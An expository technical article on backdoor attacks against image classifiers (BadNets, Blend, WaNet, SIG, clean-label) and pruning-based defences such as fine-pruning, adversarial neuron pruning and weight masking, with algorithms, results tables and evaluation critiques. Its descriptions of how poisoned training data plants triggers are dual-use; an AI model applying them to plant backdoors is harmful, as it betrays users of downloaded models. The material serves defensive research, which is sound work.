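# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks by pruning neurons: adversarial perturbation, Shapley attribution and the need for clean data

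## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as it should. Much of the research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier with a backdoor typically assigns any picture containing the trigger to the class the attacker wants, called the target label, whatever else the picture shows. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might let in anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses.

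Training a large neural network takes a great deal of data and computing time, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. Whoever trained the network could have planted a backdoor. One family of defences looks for the neurons (internal computing units) that carry the backdoor in the finished network and permanently removes them, which is called pruning. An early example is fine-pruning, from 2018. Two methods from 2021 differ in how they choose the neurons to remove. Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs neurons, while ShapPruning estimates how much each one contributes to the attack's success.

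### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average mismatch between its predictions and the labels. Training treats false labels the same way as true ones, which an attacker can exploit.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network trained on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, put a few bright pixels (in one variant, a single pixel) in the bottom right corner of each copy, and added the copies to the training data with labels they chose. For example, a 7 with the bright corner might be labelled 3. They then trained an ordinary network on the mixture without changing its architecture.

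Such a training set contains pairs of sevens that differ only in the corner, one with the label 7 and the other with the label 3. The network can fit both labels only by becoming sensitive to the corner pixels. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the attacker's aim as two conditions on the network *f*, for any clean image *x* with true label *y*:

*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*B*(*x*)) = *c*(*y*)

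Here *B* is the operation that adds the trigger, and *c*(*y*) is the label the attacker wants for an image of class *y*. In an all-to-one attack, *c*(*y*) is the same class for every image. In an all-to-all attack, it depends on the true class. For instance, if *c*(*y*) = *y* + 1, the attacker wants the network to classify a 4 with the trigger as a 5.

Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor. On images with the trigger, it gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs, where the network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note. A user who checks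 such a network on held-out images finds nothing wrong, because none of those images carries the trigger.

Adapting the network to a new task doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images but 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 points on images with the trigger.

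### Other attacks in common use

BadNets remains a standard attack for testing defences. Six other attacks often appear alongside it, and they differ mainly in the form of the trigger and how the attacker plants it.

- Blend, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, lays a faint second image *k* over the whole input *x*, giving α*k* + (1 − α)*x* with a small α.
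- In the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a second network generates a different trigger for every image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- WaNet adds no pattern at all but bends the image very slightly, always with the same smooth warp.
- The sinusoidal attack (SIG), from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds faint wave-like stripes to some training images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
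- Clean-label attacks, of which SIG is one, use only poisoned images whose labels look correct to a human.
- The Trojan attack starts from a network that someone has already trained, derives an effective trigger pattern from it, and adds the backdoor by further training.

Clean-label attacks have a problem that BadNets does not, because a network trained on a picture of a dog with a trigger and the label "dog" can learn the label from the dog and ignore the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gets round this by making the poisoned images hard to classify from their content. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one way to do so, which is to perturb images of the target class towards other classes before adding the trigger. SIG instead relies on altering many images. On MNIST, Barni and colleagues found that the attack weakened quickly once they altered less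 than 20% of the target class's training images.

Correct-looking labels protect the attacker from someone who inspects the training data, but a defender who receives only the finished network never sees that data. For this defender, the form of the trigger matters more. The defender can search for a fixed patch by optimisation, as ShapPruning does. An input-aware trigger leaves no single pattern to find, and Nguyen and Tran reported that their attack passed Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for an abnormally small pattern that can send every image to one class.

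### The defender's position

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, describe the situation that most pruning work assumes. The defender has downloaded a network from an untrusted party, had no part in its training, and has no access to the training data. They do not know the trigger or the target label and, in practice, do not know whether the network has a backdoor at all.

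The defender has the network itself and can read every weight, run any input through it, and change any part of it. Usually they also have a little clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without the trigger. In Wu and Wang's main experiments this was 500 images, 1% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) treats even that small set as optional.

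A defender with enough clean data could train a new network, and would have had little need to download one. Because clean data is scarce, the defender instead aims to remove the backdoor while keeping what the downloaded network has usefully learned.

### Measuring whether a repair worked

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images with the trigger that the network classifies as the target label. A good repair keeps ACC close to its original value and brings ASR close to zero.

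Chen and colleagues already used attack success rate (ASR) in roughly this sense in 2017, but the definition needs a restriction for all-to-one attacks. Wu and Wang exclude test images whose true class is the target class before computing ASR. Suppose a test set has 100 images from each of ten classes, and the target label is "airplane". If a defender removes the backdoor completely and the repaired network classifies every image correctly, with or without the trigger, it will still label the 100 airplane images "airplane". Counting those as successes for the attacker would give an ASR of 10%, even though no backdoor remains. Over the other 900 images, the ASR is correctly 0%.

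Counting images that already belong to the target class distorts the attack success rate (ASR) most when the defence works well. Before the repair, nearly every triggered image is classified as an airplane, so the ASR is about 100% whether or not real airplanes are counted. If a partial repair leaves 45 of the 900 other images vulnerable, the true ASR is 5%, but including the 100 real airplanes raises it to 145 out of 1,000, or 14.5%. All-to-all attacks do not require this exclusion, because the attacker's label always differs from the true one.

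Even the corrected figure rarely reaches zero. A harmless network that misclassifies 6% of images, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, will classify about 0.7% of the non-airplanes as airplanes. Differences between defences below one per cent are therefore weak evidence of how much of a backdoor remains.

### Neurons, weights and edges

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The usual function, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image and performs the same calculation at every position. The resulting map of outputs is called a channel. Because every position in a channel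 shares one filter, pruning researchers count the whole channel as one neuron. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), pruning a neuron means reducing the number of a layer's output channels by one.

In the MNIST network from the BadNets experiments, the second convolutional layer has 32 channels. Each has a filter that reads the 16 channels of the previous layer through a 5 × 5 window, so pruning one channel removes 400 filter weights together, whereas smaller cuts remove individual weights.

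| What the defender removes | What changes in this layer |
|---|---|
| A neuron | One channel disappears with all 400 of its weights; 31 channels remain |
| A weight | One of the 400 numbers becomes zero; the channel keeps working, with a slightly different output |
| An edge | The link from one earlier channel to this one goes, which sets 25 weights to zero; both channels keep their other links |

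Pruning whole neurons instead of individual weights leaves the defender with fewer decisions. ResNet-18, a common test network, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, and they say this small number is why their method can work with so little clean data. But pruning neurons is less precise, because removing a neuron that serves both the backdoor and ordinary classification damages both.

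### Fine-pruning and the dormant-neuron assumption

Fine-pruning came from an observation in the BadNets experiments. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks for face and speech recognition. They reasoned that a trained network has spare capacity, and that the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

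In their defence, the defender runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average output. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average output, and stops when ACC has fallen by more than a chosen amount. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on the clean data, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because they considered its neurons to have the largest effect on the network's behaviour.

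Without the trigger, the defender cannot measure ASR and has to use ACC to decide when to stop pruning. In the experiments, pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. Next came neurons that only the trigger activated, and ASR collapsed while ACC held steady. After that, pruning reached neurons that clean inputs needed. ASR collapsed only after between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, so a cautious defender who stopped at half would have achieved little.

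Stopping when ACC had dropped by more than 4%, Liu and colleagues obtained these results from the pruning step alone:

| Task | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign figures measure something different from the other two. That attack had no target label and any wrong answer counted as a success, so Liu and colleagues defined ASR as the relative loss of accuracy caused by the trigger. A value of 35% means that the trigger reduced accuracy by 35% of its value on clean signs.

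Fine-tuning after pruning lowered the speech attack's success rate further, to 2%, and the traffic-sign attack's to 29%. Fine-tuning without pruning left them at 44% and 92%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the backdoor neurons being inactive on clean data, which also makes them easy to find. If a neuron outputs zero on all the clean data, training on that data doesn't change its weights, so they stay as the attacker left them.

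Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs do not use. Training does not guarantee this, and Liu and colleagues built an attack that puts clean and backdoor behaviour into the same neurons. The method also struggled against attacks that were not designed to evade it. In 2021 Wu and Wang tested the full procedure, including fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. It cut the ASR of BadNets from almost 100% to 5%, but left the all-to-one input-aware attack at 21% and Blend, which predates fine-pruning, at 65%. Wu and Wang blame the defence's reliance on a rule of thumb and its restriction to a single layer. Their own method prunes across all layers and selects neurons by their sensitivity to perturbation instead of their inactivity on clean inputs.

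## Adversarial neuron pruning: finding neurons by perturbing them

An ordinary adversarial attack makes small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it. Wu and Wang made small changes to the network's neurons instead, and found that networks with a backdoor broke down more easily than networks without one. Their defence, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), learns which neurons cause the breakdown and removes them.

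### How backdoored networks respond to perturbation

In symbols, a neuron outputs σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* are its weights, *b* is its bias, *h* are the outputs of the previous layer and σ is the nonlinear function. Wu and Wang multiply its weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that it outputs

σ((1 + δ) *w*·*h* + (1 + ξ) *b*)

Every neuron has its own δ and ξ, both of which must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.4, no weight or bias can change by more than 40% of its size. As *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022) stresses, all the weights of one neuron grow or shrink together, so a perturbation of ResNet-18 consists of 9,620 numbers, two for each of its 4,810 neurons.

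The defender looks for the values of δ and ξ that most increase the loss on clean images. The loss measures the mismatch between predictions and labels, which training normally reduces. Wu and Wang start from random values, calculate whether raising or lowering each one would increase the loss, move each a small step in that direction, and pull back any that have left the allowed range. In this first experiment they took 300 steps of size 0.001.

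They did this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one benign, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same perturbation budget, both backdoored networks misclassified more images than the benign one. The benign network's errors tended towards a class that had no special role, while the backdoored networks assigned most of the images they got wrong to the target label, even though none of these images carried a trigger.

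Class imbalance doesn't account for this effect, at least in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where Wu and Wang tested the possibility. BadNets relabels 5% of the images from the other nine classes, which leaves 7,250 training images with the target label and 4,750 with each of the others. A network trained on such a set might favour the largest class under any kind of stress. To check, Wu and Wang replaced the mislabelled images with extra genuine pictures of the target class and trained another benign network on the result. Its error rate under perturbation was almost the same as that of the first benign network. They also tested a network with a SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced because the attacker changes no labels. That network was also more sensitive than the benign ones, and most of its errors were predictions of the target label.

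### Why a small change can switch on a silent neuron

Wu and Wang's explanation uses the idea behind fine-pruning, that backdoor neurons barely activate on clean inputs. A neuron that is inactive on these inputs can still be close to activating.

A ReLU neuron whose weighted input on some clean image is 1.0 and whose bias is −1.1 outputs 0, because the total is −0.1. With ε = 0.4, the most harmful perturbation raises the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, so the neuron outputs 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74. An ordinary neuron with a weighted input of 3 and a bias of −1 outputs 2 before the same perturbation and 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6 after it.

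The ordinary neuron has changed more in absolute terms, but it was already active, so later layers receive a stronger version of a signal they often get from clean images. The silent neuron is now active too. If it belongs to the backdoor, later layers normally receive its signal mainly from images with the trigger, so they favour the target label.

How close to switching on must a silent neuron be? Write *a* for a positive weighted input and −*c* for a negative bias. The neuron can switch on if (1 + ε)*a* is greater than (1 − ε)*c*, that is, if

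*c* / *a* < (1 + ε) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.4 the right-hand side is about 2.33, and for ε = 0.1 it is about 1.22. A larger budget can therefore activate neurons that are further below the activation threshold. If the weighted input and the bias are both negative, no budget below 1 can activate the neuron directly, because multiplying negative numbers by positive factors leaves them negative. Only changes in earlier layers, which the defender perturbs at the same time, could activate it.

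### The objective

To turn this sensitivity into a defence, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They then look for the masks that solve

min over *m* of [ α · *L*(*m* ⊙ *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ) ⊙ *w*, (1 + ξ) ⊙ *b*) ]

Here *L* is the loss on the defender's clean data, and *m*, *w*, *b*, δ and ξ now stand for the values of all neurons together. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by the factor for that neuron. The left-hand term is the masked network's loss without perturbation, and the right-hand term is its loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. As α increases from 0 to 1, the optimization gives more weight to preserving accuracy and less to resisting perturbation.

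The perturbation δ is added to the mask, so a neuron's weights can reach at most *m* + ε times their original size. Lowering the mask lowers that ceiling. The two neurons from the example show what this does, again with ε = 0.4:

| Mask | Silent neuron, no perturbation | Silent neuron, worst perturbation | Ordinary neuron, no perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
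| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the silent neuron's mask does not increase the loss on clean images, and it makes the perturbation harmless once the mask is below 0.26. Lowering the ordinary neuron's mask weakens a signal that classification may need, which raises both terms of the objective. The optimisation therefore tends to lower the silent neuron's mask and keep the ordinary neuron's mask high. However, the objective does not require a backdoor neuron to be silent. The optimisation can also lower the mask of a neuron that is active on clean images if perturbing that neuron does enough damage and the network can classify accurately without it.

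When a mask ends at 0, Wu and Wang set the neuron's weights to zero but keep its bias, to avoid lowering ACC further. The pruned neuron then outputs the same constant for every input, and this constant can be absorbed into the next layer's biases.

### The algorithm step by step

Ideally every mask would be exactly 0 or 1, but searching all combinations of 4,810 such choices is not feasible. Wu and Wang let the masks take any value in between, adjust them gradually, and round at the end:

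1. Set every mask to 1, so that the network starts unpruned.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images.
3. Draw a random δ and a random ξ for every neuron, uniformly between −ε and ε.
4. Calculate whether increasing each δ and ξ would raise or lower the loss, and move it by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Clip every δ and ξ back to the range from −ε to ε.
6. With the perturbation fixed, adjust the masks by one gradient step that lowers the weighted sum of the two losses, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
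7. Return to step 2 until the masks settle. Wu and Wang ran 2,000 rounds.
8. Set masks at or below a threshold, 0.2 in the main experiments, to 0 and all others to 1.

Steps 3 to 5 replace the 300 small steps of the first experiment with a single large one. Suppose the loss rises with δ and ε is 0.4. A random start of −0.3 moves to 0.1, while a random start of 0.1 moves to 0.5 and is clipped to 0.4. This gives a rough approximation of the worst perturbation, but it requires only one extra gradient calculation per round.

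The random start helps the search test silent neurons. While a ReLU neuron is off, small changes to its weights and bias don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. A search that always started from the unperturbed network would never perturb the silent neuron in the example. A random start switches that neuron on in about 39% of draws, and the gradient then shows whether its activity does harm. This is also why step 3 belongs inside the loop. In *TARE*, a study of how researchers measure the accuracy lost to backdoor defences, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report that their first version of ANP drew the random values only once. They later corrected this and three other mistakes.

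The ninth line of the printed algorithm also contains an error. It is meant to clip ξ but has δ on its right-hand side, so a literal implementation would overwrite every bias perturbation with a copy of the weight perturbation. This matters because, with δ = ξ, an unmasked neuron's total is multiplied by a single positive number, which can't change its sign. The silent neuron in the example would go from −0.1 to −0.14 and stay off.

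### Networks with batch normalisation

Most modern image networks, ResNet-18 included, place a batch normalisation step between the weighted sum and the nonlinear function. For each channel, it subtracts the mean μ of the values in the current batch and divides by their standard deviation *s*. It then multiplies by a trained scale γ and adds a trained shift β:

γ (*z* − μ) / *s* + β

Here *z* is the neuron's total before normalisation. If the defender multiplies the weights and bias by 1.4, then *z*, μ and *s* all grow by a factor of 1.4, so the output stays the same and the defender learns nothing about the neuron.

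Wu and Wang therefore perturb the scale and the shift, which act after the normalisation. The scale becomes (1 + δ)γ and the shift becomes (1 + ξ)β, and the mask multiplies the scale. Pruning a channel sets its scale to zero, so the channel outputs only its shift, which is again a constant. Xu and colleagues also corrected the mistake of multiplying the whole output of the normalisation by the mask, which removes the constant as well.

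### Results on six attacks

In the main test, Wu and Wang trained backdoored ResNet-18 networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave the defender 500 clean images from the rest. They used BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack in all-to-one and all-to-all versions, SIG, and the clean-label attack that makes its poisoned images hard to classify. For BadNets and Blend, they poisoned 5% of the images outside the target class. For SIG and the clean-label attack, they poisoned 80% of the images in the target class. They ran ANP with ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2 against every attack.

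They compared it with fine-tuning at two learning rates, fine-pruning, and mode connectivity repair, which finds a path through weight space between two backdoored networks and takes a network from partway along it. The table gives the ASR after each defence, averaged over five runs, with the average loss of ACC in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | ANP |
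|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 11.70% | 2.95% | 5.34% | 5.70% | 0.45% |
| Blend | 100.0% | 47.17% | 10.20% | 65.39% | 13.57% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 98.49% | 0.99% | 1.70% | 20.73% | 30.23% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 1.36% | 1.83% | 32.36% | 35.17% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label | 99.94% | 12.51% | 1.17% | 3.40% | 12.77% | 3.98% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.40% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.52% | 0.28% |
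| Average loss of ACC (points) | – | 3.53 | 7.04 | 2.00 | 7.70 | 1.47 |

On average, ANP lowered ASR by 96.44 points. Fine-tuning at the higher rate lowered it almost as much, by 94.55 points, but lost almost five times as much ACC. Fine-pruning also preserved ACC fairly well, but ANP reached a lower ASR on Blend and the two input-aware attacks.

All the methods reduced SIG's ASR to about half a per cent or less, so SIG doesn't help distinguish them. Against the clean-label attack, ANP left a higher ASR than fine-pruning and the faster fine-tuning. Its results for that attack varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.83 points, so the small gap to fine-pruning means little. ANP lost the most accuracy against BadNets, where ACC fell from 93.73% to 90.20%, compared with 92.18% with fine-pruning. Over the other five attacks, ANP lost about one point on average.

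ANP did this well by only removing neurons, with no fine-tuning afterwards, whereas all the other methods retrain the network's weights. It took 241.5 seconds on average, compared with 93.8 for fine-tuning, 286.1 for mode connectivity repair and 1,427.1 for fine-pruning.

A defender with less computing time can stop much earlier. On a BadNets network, Wu and Wang compared masks after 20, 100, 400 and 2,000 rounds, pruning neurons in order from the lowest mask value upwards. After 20 rounds, pruning 4% of the neurons cut ASR to 6.28%, but ACC also fell to 86.65%, and ASR rose again once more than 10% of the neurons were pruned. After 100 rounds, ASR no longer rose again in this way, and the results were comparable to those after 2,000 rounds as long as the defender pruned less than about 8% of the neurons.

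The longest run had to prune about one percentage point more of the network than the shorter runs to lower ASR. Wu and Wang suspect that some neurons unrelated to the backdoor are also sensitive, and that the masks of these neurons shrink only late in the optimisation. Such neurons must exist, because benign networks also misclassify images when their neurons are perturbed, though less readily.

### What the perturbation contributes

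With α = 1 the perturbed loss drops out of the objective, and the masks depend only on accuracy on clean images. Wu and Wang ran this version on a BadNets network as a control. No mask came close to 0, and ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation. When they included the perturbation, some masks went to 0 and ASR fell.

The control masks, which were optimised without perturbation, still contained some information about the backdoor. When Wu and Wang pruned neurons in order from the lowest mask value, ASR became low after about 5% were removed, both in the control and with ANP. Beyond 5%, ACC dropped sharply in the control but not with ANP. In the control, backdoor neurons and neurons needed for classification were mixed near the bottom of the ranking, and the perturbation separated them.

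At least some of the neurons the backdoor relied on in this network were probably active on clean images, contrary to the assumption that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean inputs. In the control, a neuron that is inactive on every clean image would keep a mask of 1 and come last in the pruning order, but ASR fell early.

### Budget and number of steps

ANP approximates the worst perturbation with one step, and one might expect a more careful search to give a better defence. Wu and Wang tested this against Blend by repeating the perturbation step up to ten times per round, at a small and a large budget:

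| Budget ε | Steps | Neurons pruned | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

With the small budget, ten steps remove almost all of the attack's effect, as expected, while one step is too weak to expose the backdoor neurons. With the large budget, one step works better than ten. Wu and Wang explain that a strong search with a large budget makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the masks no longer single out the backdoor neurons. They settled on one step with a fairly large budget, partly because ten steps take about four times as long.

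The reversal means that solving the printed objective more accurately can make the defence worse. ANP's success at ε = 0.4 depends on solving the inner maximisation only approximately.

The defender would also have trouble noticing this failure. When the number of steps increased from one to ten at ε = 0.4, ANP pruned 63 more neurons and ended with a higher ACC. Both changes look like improvements to someone who has only clean images, but ASR rose from under half a per cent to almost a third.

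With a single step on BadNets, a budget of ε = 0.2 left ASR at 7.45%, while very large budgets lowered ACC because the masks no longer converged to a good solution. Wu and Wang call the method stable for ε between 0.2 and 0.7, but the ASR at 0.2 is well above the 0.45% in the main test.

### Pruning by threshold or by fraction

After the optimisation, the defender removes either a fixed fraction of the neurons, starting with those that have the smallest mask values, or every neuron whose mask value is below a fixed threshold.

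Wu and Wang compared these rules on BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, VGG-19, and MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. No single fraction worked well for all four. ResNet-18 had a low ASR only after 5% of its neurons were pruned, whereas MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy if more than 5% were pruned. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high ACC and low ASR in all four networks, so they prune by threshold.

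The right number of neurons to prune can also depend on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, ANP pruned 328 neurons from a network with a SIG backdoor when 5% of the data was poisoned, and 466 at 10%. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has no basis for choosing the number in advance.

The common range of thresholds worked for MobileNet-V2 only after Wu and Wang halved the budget from 0.4 to 0.2, because the optimisation did not converge at 0.4. A defender could probably detect this problem, since the losses that fail to settle are measured on clean data.

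### Which layers to prune

A small experiment on MNIST suggests why it matters that ANP, unlike fine-pruning, covers the whole network. Wu and Wang put a BadNets backdoor into a network with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer. They then applied ANP to different parts of it:

| Where ANP could prune | Neurons pruned | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (before the defence) | 0 of 560 | 99.99% | 99.34% |
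| All layers | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |

Pruning two channels in the second convolutional layer removed nearly all of the backdoor. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer was less effective and lowered ACC by almost seven points. Wu and Wang conjecture that a network detects simple patterns, such as a bright square, in its early layers, so the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor are in those layers. By the later layers, the trigger's effects have presumably spread across many neurons that are also used for ordinary classification.

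A five-layer fully connected network trained on the same task was harder to repair. ANP had to remove 560 of its 2,000 neurons. This brought ASR down to 1.93%, but ACC fell from 98.08% to 93.86%.

These are toy networks with one simple trigger, and the best place to prune may well differ for other networks and triggers. *GhostWord* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on speech recognition, tests ANP as one of the defences but applies it only to the feed-forward layers, because pruning additional neurons did not consistently improve robustness. Feed-forward layers are fully connected, the type that responded worst in the MNIST experiment. For image classifiers, where Wu and Wang tested it most thoroughly, a reasonable default is to include all layers and use the masks to choose which neurons to prune.

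### Choosing the settings when the attack is unknown

A defender who runs ANP has to choose α, ε, the number of steps and the threshold without being able to measure ASR. Wu and Wang suggest tuning α on a known attack. For example, a defender who doesn't know that their network contains a Blend backdoor can try different values of α on a network with a BadNets backdoor, find that 0.2 works well, and use 0.2 on the suspect network, where it also works.

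The evidence for this is a comparison of BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack. For all three, ASR stayed low until α passed about 0.5, and ACC remained high across the range. On BadNets, any α from 0.1 to 0.6 kept ASR below 4% and ACC at 90% or more. The main test adds some support, since α = 0.2 also worked against SIG and the input-aware attacks. Because almost any moderate value works, tuning α on the wrong attack does little harm.

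This advice is hard to follow, though, because Wu and Wang trained their BadNets network on 45,000 images, and a defender with only 500 can't train a comparable one. They would need to find a similar dataset or get a network with a known backdoor from someone else. Either way, the network should probably have the same architecture as the suspect one, since MobileNet-V2 needed a different budget. The comparison across attacks also varies only α, while the Blend results show that the budget and the number of steps can decide whether the defence works at all.

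Later tests suggest that the threshold deserves more attention than α. *BackdoorBench* reports that ANP performed very well at all five poisoning rates tested, except against a few attacks. But the benchmark's code, in the July 2025 version that Xu and colleagues examined, doesn't use a fixed threshold. It tries a series of thresholds and discards those that reduce ACC by 10% or more of its original value. It then keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set, a choice that a real defender can't make.

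Xu and colleagues went back to 225 saved runs and, in each, chose the threshold that pruned the most within the same accuracy limit, a rule that a defender could use. On BadNets, this rule removed the backdoor from all 11 networks, as the benchmark's rule had. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned networks, so the benchmark's use of ASR made little difference to whether the backdoor was removed.

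The choice of rule made a large difference on networks without a backdoor. For each poisoned network, Xu and colleagues had trained a counterpart in the same way with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. ANP lowered the ACC of the BadNets counterparts by an average of 2.49 points under the benchmark's rule and 6.44 points under the defender's rule. For the WaNet counterparts, the loss rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points. When no backdoor is present, the measured ASR is only noise, and choosing the threshold with the lowest ASR often means pruning hardly anything. The benchmark's rule therefore understates how much accuracy harmless networks would lose in practice, where a defender can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

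A stricter accuracy limit reduces the loss of accuracy but may leave the backdoor in place. Xu and colleagues trained their own BadNets networks and allowed ANP to lose at most two points of accuracy, measured on the defender's own data. ANP brought ASR to 5% or less in 3 of 14 networks, and the average ASR after pruning was 51%. In two smaller checks with three networks each, ANP pruned nothing within the limit, and ASR stayed at 90% or above. These networks differ from the benchmark's in architecture and training, which could also explain the weaker results.

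Wu and Wang's fixed threshold of 0.2 avoids both rules, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. The evidence for it comes from Wu and Wang's own experiments, where they could see the ASR for every threshold they tried.

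## Other ways to score and mask neurons and weights

Later methods also score and mask, as ANP does, but look for the backdoor in other places, such as the network's response to a pattern added to its inputs, or what remains after the network has unlearned its clean task. They also mask different parts of the network, from single weights to the inputs of the final layer.

### Masking single weights

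Adversarial weight masking (AWM), which *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* introduced in 2022, perturbs the images instead of the neurons and gives every weight its own mask. It looks for the masks that solve

min over *m* of [ α · *L*(*x*; *m* ⊙ θ) + β · max over Δ of *L*(*x* + Δ; *m* ⊙ θ) + γ · ‖*m*‖₁ ]

Here θ contains all the network's weights, *m* holds a mask between 0 and 1 for each weight, and *L* is the loss on the clean images *x*. Δ is a single pattern, added to every image, whose absolute values sum to at most τ. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second penalises weights that let the pattern cause errors. The third, the sum of the masks, pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

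Each epoch starts with an empty pattern. Ten steps change the pattern to raise the loss, and ten more adjust the masks to lower the whole objective. The main tests ran for 100 epochs, or about 1,000 updates of each kind. The printed algorithm has the signs of both updates reversed, so following it literally would produce a pattern that lowers the loss and masks that raise the objective.

The pattern only needs to exploit the same weights as the real trigger, not match it, and a backdoor is an easy way to make the model misclassify many images at once. The default limit on the pattern's total size, τ = 1,000, allows a large change to about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas one of the real triggers in the tests had a total size of only about 115.

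The paper argues for using AWM on small networks with batch normalisation, where ANP removes a whole channel at a time. ResNet-18 has thousands of channels and can spare some. The small VGG network in the AWM tests has only 448, and its second layer has 32, each with 288 weights. Removing one of those 32 can discard features needed to classify clean images. AWM masks each weight separately, so it can weaken the connections that serve the backdoor and leave the rest of the channel unchanged. It also keeps intermediate mask values instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, so the defender does not have to choose a pruning threshold.

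The main test compared AWM with ANP and I-BAU against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Like AWM, I-BAU searches for a harmful input pattern, but it fine-tunes the weights instead of masking them. The table shows the results averaged over the five attacks, with 500 clean images.

| Defence | ResNet-18: ACC | ResNet-18: ASR | Small VGG: ACC | Small VGG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 99.5% | 86.1% | 99.4% |
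| ANP | 83.5% | 20.3% | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| I-BAU | 81.2% | 16.0% | 79.0% | 10.0% |
| AWM | 85.2% | 10.6% | 79.3% | 11.8% |

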